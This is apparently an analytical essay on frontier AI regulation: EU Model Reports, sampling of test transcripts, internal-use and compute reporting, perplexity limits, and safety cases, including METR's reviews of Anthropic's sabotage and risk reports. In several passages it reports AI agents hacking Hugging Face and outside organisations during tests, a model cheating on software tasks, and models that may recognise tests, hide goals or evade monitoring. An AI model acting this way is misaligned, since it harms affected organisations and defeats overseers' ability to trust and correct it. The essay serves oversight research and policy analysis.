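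A developer can also do less if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other reason to think the new model is materially more dangerous.

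If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the outside evaluation and the public summary. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the AI Office already has a report on, but the developer still has to justify the comparison.

But the reference model can be any model released before the Code, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Small increases could also add up if a developer uses each new model as the reference for the next. Three successive gains of two points would take Model M from 46% to 52%, past its own limit. The developer has to leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison, but again the Code gives no figure.

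### What five samples can reveal

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of what the testers gave the model and what it produced. If a flaw affects a share p of the answers, the chance that n random samples will include at least one flawed answer is:

> P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the flaw affects 10% of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 41% in five samples (1 − 0.9^5) and 99.5% in fifty.

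| Share of answers with the flaw | 5 samples | 50 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 95% |

In the run of Model M's test that the regulator's testers re-marked, the strict answer key affected six answers in 100. Five samples would have only about a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and the reader would need to know enough virology to spot the mistake. The model's 14 refusals would be easier to find, with a 53% chance that at least one appeared.

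A regulator can also learn little from five samples about how common a flaw is. If all five look fine, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the flaw affects less than about 45% of answers. If one of the five is flawed, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

These figures understate the rule's usefulness, because it applies to every relevant evaluation separately. If a software fault cut off 10% of answers in each of 20 evaluations, the AI Office would almost certainly see the fault in its 100 samples. Even one sample shows what kind of question the developer asked, which the company reports from spring 2025 did not.

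Random samples will usually miss a rare but important event. If a model tried to break out of its test environment in one of 1,000 runs, a random sample of five would have a 0.5% chance of including that run. The Code deals with this by requiring developers to hand over any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. This works only if the developer notices the transcript and admits its importance.

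The reporting rules rely heavily on the AI Office's power to ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw, the Office would need 29 samples if the flaw affected 10% of answers and 299 if it affected 1%. At the eight minutes per answer assumed earlier, an expert could check five samples in 40 minutes, but 299 would take about 40 hours. The Office had 40 people working on AI safety in June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Like EMA with its patient data, it therefore needs a quick way to decide where to look more closely.

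Developers also have to keep their test transcripts so that they can comply with any further request, because they can't know in advance which test the AI Office will choose, whereas SB 53 doesn't put this pressure on them.

The Code doesn't define "sufficiently large", so a company could offer 50 samples when the Office wants 300. The developer also draws the samples itself, so a dishonest one could choose good answers and call them random. The Office could prevent this by having the developer number all the answers and then choosing which numbers to see.

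### A verdict along with its evidence

The Code still requires the developer to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and the developer may go ahead with the model only if they are. A Model Report thus contains the first four of the five levels of detail described at the start, from the overall verdict to methods and elicitation, and a small part of the fifth.

The written justification, like a safety case, shows how the company weighed a bad cyberattack score against good safeguards and who took responsibility for the release, which a list of 30 test results would not show. If the report also includes the results, a reader can accept them all and still reject the company's conclusion.

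Itemised evidence also lets readers see when a developer has set itself an easy standard. Under the Code, as under the American state laws, developers set their own thresholds, which AI Frontiers counted among the Code's main gaps. Model M's developer could raise its biological threshold, as it could in California, but the report would still include the 46% result, next to the human scores and the results for other versions.

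Details of the method can change what a score means. In the earlier invented example, a low score reduced the chance that a model was over the biological threshold from 10% to about 2%. If the report shows that elicitation was thorough enough that only 5% of dangerous models would have scored low, the chance falls to 0.6%. If the testers allowed one attempt and no tools, so that 60% of dangerous models would have scored low, it falls only to about 7%. A regulator who has the score but not the method can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

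Samwald and colleagues gave related reasons in the Code's opening recitals. They described methods for making these models safe as still evolving and called for precaution where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. They required the samples so that someone outside the company could interpret the results independently. But they also wrote that the level of detail in reporting "should be proportionate to the systemic risks".

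### Industry's objections

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code is more detailed than the Act, which doesn't mention five random samples or a developer's plans for the next six months. But the Act does require developers of these models to document their evaluation methods and results and give them to the AI Office on request. The main change under the Code is that companies send such information without being asked.

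The Act still requires Meta, which stayed outside the Code, to show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests, for example, that a non-signatory compare its own measures with those in the Code. As Christoph notes, the Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail. Staying outside the Code would therefore be a poor way to reduce paperwork, but a company might still prefer it if it had a better method than the Code's or wanted to dispute what the Act requires.

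Euronews (2025) reported that the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, had asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before the Act's key obligations took effect. Their request concerned the Act as a whole, so it isn't strong evidence that Model Reports are too detailed. Mistral signed the Code anyway. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, but kept to its timetable for developers of general-purpose models.

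Companies also worry about trade secrets, as R Street did about US state laws. In the EU, the AI Office has a legal duty to keep the full report confidential. Companies have to publish at most a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. This protects trade secrets well, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies supply their five samples or how closely anyone reads them.

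### The first information requests

For a year before it gained its formal powers, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which are discussions with companies about their risk assessments. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use formal powers when talking isn't enough.

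On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the Office, found the requests more complicated than their title suggested. Mätzler inferred that the Office expected companies to have already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Companies whose models did pose systemic risk got additional questions.

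Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a second request and then impose a fine.

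It is less clear how many companies received the safety questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients worldwide, but Euractiv linked that number to separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models but had left out others with which it was already in close contact.

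Most of these questions match items in the Model Report, such as security measures and evaluators' access. A company that had filed a complete report would have had many of the answers ready, which supports the view that non-signatories don't avoid the work. The questions also show that the Office wants to know how a safeguard operates, not only whether it exists. But the questions Virkkunen described were about companies' practices and didn't demand test scores or transcripts, so they give little indication of how the Office would interpret "all results" or "a sufficiently large number" of samples.

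OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about an incident. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations during a test. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission spokesman had already warned in September that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. The Office was evidently unwilling to let the two signatories decide how much evidence was enough, although this dispute wasn't about Model Reports.

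In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January. The case may depend on the Act's research exemption. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

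## Reports on internal use of models and on computing power

Most of the agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so a report due at release would have come too late to warn anyone about it. If a company never releases a model, it would not have to file such a report at all.

Developers often use their best models themselves for weeks or months before selling them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, six weeks before the company announced it. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The newest was well ahead of the company's best public model, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心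 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

Customers and outside researchers can't examine a model that a company uses only internally. The company may also run versions without safety training, and it may let its models work on the code, data and tests that go into the next model. If a model tampered with that work, the damage could pass to later models. California and New York require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but leave what the summaries contain almost entirely to the developer.

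### What a breakdown of compute could reveal

Computing power is one of the few things about internal use that a company can count. It goes partly into training, which builds a model, and partly into inference, which means running the model to get answers. Suppose Model M's developer reported these invented shares for two quarters in which it released nothing:

| Use of compute | First quarter | Second quarter |
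|---|---|---|
| Training, including experiments | 45% | 40% |
| Inference for customers | 35% | 25% |
| Inference for the company's own staff | 20% | 35% |

A regulator could see that the company's internal use of its models had grown by three quarters, even if its total compute had stayed the same and the public had noticed nothing. The regulator would want to know what staff were using the models for. If the share of experimental compute spent on AI-designed experiments had also risen from 30% to 70%, models would probably be taking over the company's research. New models might then arrive faster, with people checking less of the work behind them.

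IFP, a Washington think tank, wants developers to publish that comparison of AI-designed and human-designed experiments, among other figures. It also asked for figures on how developers divide computing power among the stages of training, research work such as generating data, and inference for paying customers.

Shares like these are easy to misread, because a model could run thousands of trivial experiments that use a lot of compute even though the company learns little from them. "Designed by AI" is also vague. If a researcher types a one-line goal and the model chooses the settings and writes the code, the developer could count the experiment as designed by the researcher or by AI, and many experiments probably work like that.

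A rule should also fix the unit in which developers report internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report what share of their internal inference goes to models doing sensitive work, measured in FLOPs, chip-hours or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Suppose an unreleased model produces 20% of the tokens but needs five times as much compute per token as the developer's other models. It would account for 56% of the FLOPs (100 out of 180), so a developer that wanted to look cautious would report the share of tokens.

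### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues wrote a reporting guide meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU at once. It covers two threats: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or alters a model. For each threat, the developer has to discuss means, motive and opportunity.

| | A model acting on its own | An insider |
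|---|---|---|
| Means | Test scores, contribution to the company's research, ability to act or reason without detection | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when the model appears to be unobserved, cheating on tasks, recorded misbehaviour | Background checks, breaches of security rules, number of people flagged as a concern |
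| Opportunity | The model's tasks and permissions, human review, tests of the monitoring | Number of people with each kind of access, logging, security tests |

The items about research go well beyond what developers have to report now. A developer would state what share of the engineering tasks in its own codebase the model can solve and how much less compute the developer needs each year to reach the same test score. It would also compare its spending on inference for research with its researchers' salaries, and compare how AI-only, human-only and mixed teams perform on matched tasks. Public benchmarks can't provide this information because they don't measure how useful a model is with a particular company's code and equipment.

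Under motive, developers would report any worrying behaviour they had seen, with a deliberately low bar for including it. They would also have to explain why serious misbehaviour in another company's model wouldn't occur in theirs.

Under opportunity, developers would report what fraction of known bad behaviours their automated monitoring catches and how often it raises false alarms. Instead of writing only "we monitor our internal agents", they might report that the monitoring caught 180 of 200 planted examples. Readers would then know that it misses at least some misbehaviour, and could ask whether real cases would be harder to spot than planted ones.

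A regulator also needs to know whether a company's conclusion rests on a lack of means, motive or opportunity. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to fail soonest, since models keep improving. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims. Arguments from lack of opportunity are strongest when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. If one developer reports "low risk" because its model is weak and another because its controls are well tested, the first conclusion would probably become outdated sooner.

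The guide asks for more detail in some cases than in others. If an internal system is riskier than anything the developer has released, the developer checks whether its last safety case still holds. If the argument has largely failed, for example because the model has become much better at evading monitoring, the developer sends the regulator a full new safety case within 14 days. If only part has failed, it updates that part by the same deadline. A serious, unforeseen incident such as the Hugging Face hack also calls for a new safety case. Otherwise, the developer files a quarterly report that may mostly repeat the last one. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up, a problem that the EU's rule on "similarly safe" models only partly addresses.

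The weak point is that the developer decides whether its own argument has failed. The safety standard could also become less strict. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk compared with AI systems already available to the public. If another company releases a more dangerous model, that standard becomes easier to meet without making anyone safer.

Some of the guide's other requirements would make evasion harder. Developers would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusion, explain any missing evidence, and describe their full evaluation methods in a technical annex. The material on insiders would go into a separate confidential annex because it could help a disloyal employee.

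### What developers would disclose, and the risks

Charnock and colleagues start from the questions an outsider would ask about internal models. Their list covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, training-data generation or safety testing, even if the public can use the same model. Delaney and colleagues use a narrower definition, which leaves out an ordinary public model unless the company gives it extra abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. The broader definition is better for tracking how far AI has taken over research, because a company can automate a good deal of its research with models it already sells.

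| Category | What the developer would disclose | Risk of disclosing it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, differences from public models, share of internal inference | Rivals learn its plans or speed up their own research | Approximate figures, a delay before publication, or disclosure only to regulators |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, how many changes to training systems an expert reviews | Rivals learn how it works, and the public may object to how little people supervise | A general public summary, with details for trusted outsiders |
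| Safeguards | Types of protection, how the company tested them, scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to avoid them | A general public description and secure transfer of the rest |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to bad behaviour | Embarrassment, which may also discourage the company from looking for problems | Confidential outside review |

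Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Since answering every question might be too much to ask, Charnock and colleagues picked four priorities, which do not include the compute split. The four are what worrying behaviour the company monitors and how it would respond; how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones; what safeguards are in place; and what proportion of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

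A developer could answer three of these four questions in general terms. The question about human review is the most useful because it requires a number, but that number needs context. Suppose models propose 10,000 changes a week and 50 engineers split the reviews. The developer can truthfully report that humans review 100% of changes, but an engineer who spends a full 40-hour week on reviews has only 12 minutes for each. A regulator would learn more from the number of changes and reviewers than from the percentage alone.

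Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports leave a written record. However, the German banks gave low default estimates even though those were on record too, so developers might still slant their answers, particularly about how much autonomy their models have.

Advocates of more disclosure disagree about whether the law should require it. IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish research figures and how they divide their computing power, and would limit legal mandates to subjects such as risk management and incidents. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticised SB 53 as too weak, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government a closer view of that work, according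 to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

Voluntary disclosure avoids fixing definitions in law before anyone knows which figures are useful. But a company whose models were rapidly taking over its research would have the most reason to keep quiet, since rivals might hurry to catch up and regulators might step in. Mandatory confidential reports would address the fear of rivals but not of regulators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require confidential reports on internal use, but only in the form of "a summary of an assessment", much as the state laws do.

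### Counting to 10^26

Compute also determines which models the laws cover, so a developer may have a reason to count less of it. For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute is:

> FLOPs ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. If Model M has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^25 FLOPs. An auditor could check this estimate against the hardware. Training would take about 87 days on 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, if they ran at a realistic 40% of that maximum speed.

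The harder problem is deciding which work belongs to the model. Here is the rest of the invented project:

| Work | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Pretraining Model M on text | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Training a larger "teacher" model and generating answers for Model M to imitate | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Training runs the developer abandoned | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Safety testing | 0.5 × 10^25 |

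In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. SB 53 counts the computing power used for a model's original training and later fine-tuning. On a natural reading, that comes to 8.5 × 10^25 operations for Model M, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. All the computing in the table adds up to 1.4 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the technical work behind a model, including teacher models and abandoned runs, because developers could otherwise avoid the threshold by shifting compute to exempt work. It would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that testing doesn't push a company over the threshold. Model M's total would be 13.5 × 10^25 FLOP under this method.

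Their example of a misleadingly low count is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model the company had used to help train V3.

Casper and colleagues would also exempt models and data that anyone can download for free, since a developer often can't find out how much compute went into them. A company could then avoid the threshold in another way, by publishing its half-finished model and treating it as a free resource. They therefore suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the project began. But if Model M's developer had published the teacher seven months before, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^25, below the threshold again.

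The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024 that would leave abandoned runs and repeated calculations out of the compute count. A narrow count is easier to produce, and it can be hard to decide which model a general research experiment belongs to. Because of such difficulties, Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates, but they want developers to file an itemised account that explains each estimate and exemption. They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a company that pays people to write its training data spends a lot of money but uses almost no compute, while one that generates the data with a model does the reverse.

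The itemised account is the most valuable of these ideas, because officials will never foresee every exemption that a developer might claim. Whether "Model M is below 10^26 FLOPs" is true depends on the counting rule, and the five rows above let a regulator apply its own. A company that already tracked its compute by project could provide the rows with little extra work, but it would have to justify its claim that the safety testing had no other purpose.

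In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed collecting such information. Companies would have reported quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. They would also have reported computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days at full speed. The department withdrew the proposal, which rested on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

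The 10^26 FLOP threshold may already be too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, many of them far less, as 机器之心 reported. These included models that had advanced the state of the art. His figure was for a single training run, so it presumably left out the compute used for teacher models and abandoned runs. SB 53 requires release reports only for models above the threshold, so a company could release one of the world's most capable models without California requiring a report on it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would cover more of these models.

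### Perplexity as a single yardstick

Since compute is a poor guide to ability, OpenAI has suggested measuring something closer to it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), argued in November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

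> loss = the average of −log₂(p)
>
> perplexity = 2^loss

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 2 (the average of 1, 2 and 3) and its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's results back to GPT-3.5, though he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further.

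Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea a week later and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't register what the model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with a lower loss and a higher index both indicating a better model:

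| Model | Pretraining loss | Index of overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A regulator who tracked only loss would have missed most of this progress.

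OpenAI's chart suggests the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He still welcomed the figures because they also show pretraining improving quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Kaplan also objected that developers could shift the number by changing how they arrange the training or format the test. He feared that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

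Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the leading ones (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the big companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

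Developers' figures aren't comparable with one another either. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A regulator could solve this problem by testing every model on the same secret collection of text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. It would need access to the version of each model that existed right after pretraining, which companies rarely let outsiders use.

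Kaplan would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three appear in some form under "means" in Delaney and colleagues' guide. The report could still include a line on perplexity, particularly next to the split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a developer's loss stopped falling while its reinforcement learning grew from 20% to 60% of training compute, a regulator would know that the flat loss didn't mean the models had stopped improving.

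## Safety cases and the risk reports developers publish

Even with figures on compute, monitoring or perplexity, someone has to argue that together they show a model is safe enough to use. Engineers call such a written argument, with its supporting evidence, a safety case. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Its nuclear industry and armed forces also use safety cases.

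### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim about the whole system. The author divides it into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, states the assumptions and answers the best counterarguments. Below is a short case for the claim that Model M is too weak to help a novice make a known pathogen, with invented figures as before. The last column shows what happens to each part if a successor scores 63% on the same test.

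| Part | Model M | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model does not materially raise the chance that a novice makes a known pathogen | Unsupported |
| Sub-claim 1 | Novices usually fail because they can't solve problems in the laboratory (evidence: interviews with virologists) | Still holds |
| Sub-claim 2 | The model can't solve those problems well enough to help (evidence: a score of 46%, with the limit set at 50% in advance) | Fails |
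| Sub-claim 3 | The test draws out as much ability as a novice could (evidence: a description of the elicitation) | Still holds if novices have got no better at using models |
| Assumption | Users can't give the model a search tool | Needs checking again |
| Counterargument and reply | The model may know the answers to the 14 questions it refused, but a version without safety training scored only 48% | No longer matters |

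The successor may still be safe to release, but its developer can no longer use the same argument to show that. The developer could instead argue that refusals and filters would stop a novice from using the model's knowledge. That argument needs different evidence, such as how often expert red-teamers get past the filters and how much of the traffic the filters check. OpenAI had a similar problem in August 2026. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

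A safety case can also fail when the model hasn't changed. If Model M's developer gives customers a search tool, the assumption becomes false and the 46% score no longer measures what customers can get from the model.

A regulator might reasonably ask for the parts separately. Test results in a fixed format are easier to compare across companies than long essays, and specialists can check the virology without reading about cyberattacks. Developers would also find it harder to hide a weak test behind confident prose. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers would list each safety claim with its scope and the material a reader would need to check it. If they could not show that material even to confidential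 reviewers, they could no longer use the claim to argue that a model was below a threshold or fit for release.

Without the argument that connects a developer's findings, a regulator can't tell how much depends on each one. Suppose a developer files three findings and the regulator is 80% confident in each. If any one of them would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8% (0.2³). If safety depends on all three, the chance that at least one is wrong is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Both figures assume that the findings fail independently. If a single flaw could undermine all three, such as a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, the chance that they are all wrong could be close to 20%. The EU's Code calls for a written justification as well as results, so it should give the AI Office both the findings and the argument that connects them.

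### Anthropic's case against sabotage

Anthropic has published the most explicit arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run, released with an internal review and an outside one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under its revised safety policy. It is about 100 pages long and covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use.

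Anthropic rated four threats in its report. It rated the risk from sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to known chemical and biological weapons. It rated automated research "very low" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report has no separate section on cyberattacks, although the EU's Code requires its signatories to assess them. Anthropic wrote that the report might meet some legal requirements and that the company would address others in separate documents.

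The sabotage section comes closest to a full safety case. Anthropic worried that a model with wide access inside the company might, for example, distort safety research or plant weaknesses in code. It made four general claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model:

- Its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals.
- Its tests had found no evidence of such goals.
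- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- The model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm under the company's monitoring.

Anthropic then applied these claims to eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. Some claims have more evidence behind them than others. For instance, Anthropic argued that its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power, but admitted that it had no precise definition of "narrow". It had asked an earlier Claude model to score the tasks from 0 to 100 for this danger, and none scored above 18, though the scan failed to run on what the company called a small minority of tasks.

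Anthropic had also written up this case separately in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which METR reviewed. METR saw the five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, four of them to protect intellectual property. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall verdict and judged that publishing the missing passages would not have helped the public much.

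METR disputed two important parts of the argument. It rated itself "uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 could have dangerous hidden goals, because the model might have recognised that Anthropic's artificial scenarios were tests. It had also seen the model misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own software tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

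METR accepted three of the four claims, including the second, that the tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But its doubt about the third claim weakens the second, because a clean test result is only reassuring if the model couldn't have faked it. Readers need the whole argument to see this connection, which a list of separate claims would not show.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

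Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's concerns. For example, the company disclosed that the failed scans made up 4% of training tasks and that staff had checked those tasks in other ways. But METR also learned that a test of secret sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at sabotage than the published score implied. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes.

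After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two of its significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both versions of its review on 12 March, a month after it received the draft. By then the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion. A regulator reading a report before the model's release would not have that reassurance.

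### A survey of 16 employees

The same survey mattered even more in the section on automated research. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to take over its researchers' work. It itemised the evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public software test | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| Internal research tasks, first set | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
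| Internal research tasks, second set | 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
| Pace of improvement | Roughly steady over the past year, but with low confidence |

The table shows that little evidence supported the conclusion. The model had solved nearly all of one set of research tasks and exceeded the limit on another, so neither set could still rule out the ability. A reader given only the verdict "very low" would not have known that the company was relying largely on its employees' opinions.

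METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the unpublished questions in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest chance that employees could choose was "<50%", so Anthropic would have reported the same result even if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model would soon replace an entry-level researcher.

Five employees had at first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this person as a "no". Anthropic was expected to correct the public report.

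METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, it might speed it up enough to be dangerous, for example by running every experiment while people chose the general direction. More accurate survey results would not have closed this gap, since the survey was about replacing researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. That report did not give a regulator enough reason to believe its conclusion, though the conclusion may have been right.

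### The August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a more elaborate argument about misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. It has eight main claims, many divided into sub-claims, and a section on how the assessment could be wrong. The AI writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the 186-page document claim by claim. The first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and he pointed out, as Anthropic had acknowledged, that many of the others would fail if it were false. He also doubted that Anthropic's monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, because the company had failed to notice that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs. It found out only when it reviewed old tests after the incident at OpenAI.

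Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. More detailed scores from those tests would not have helped a regulator much.

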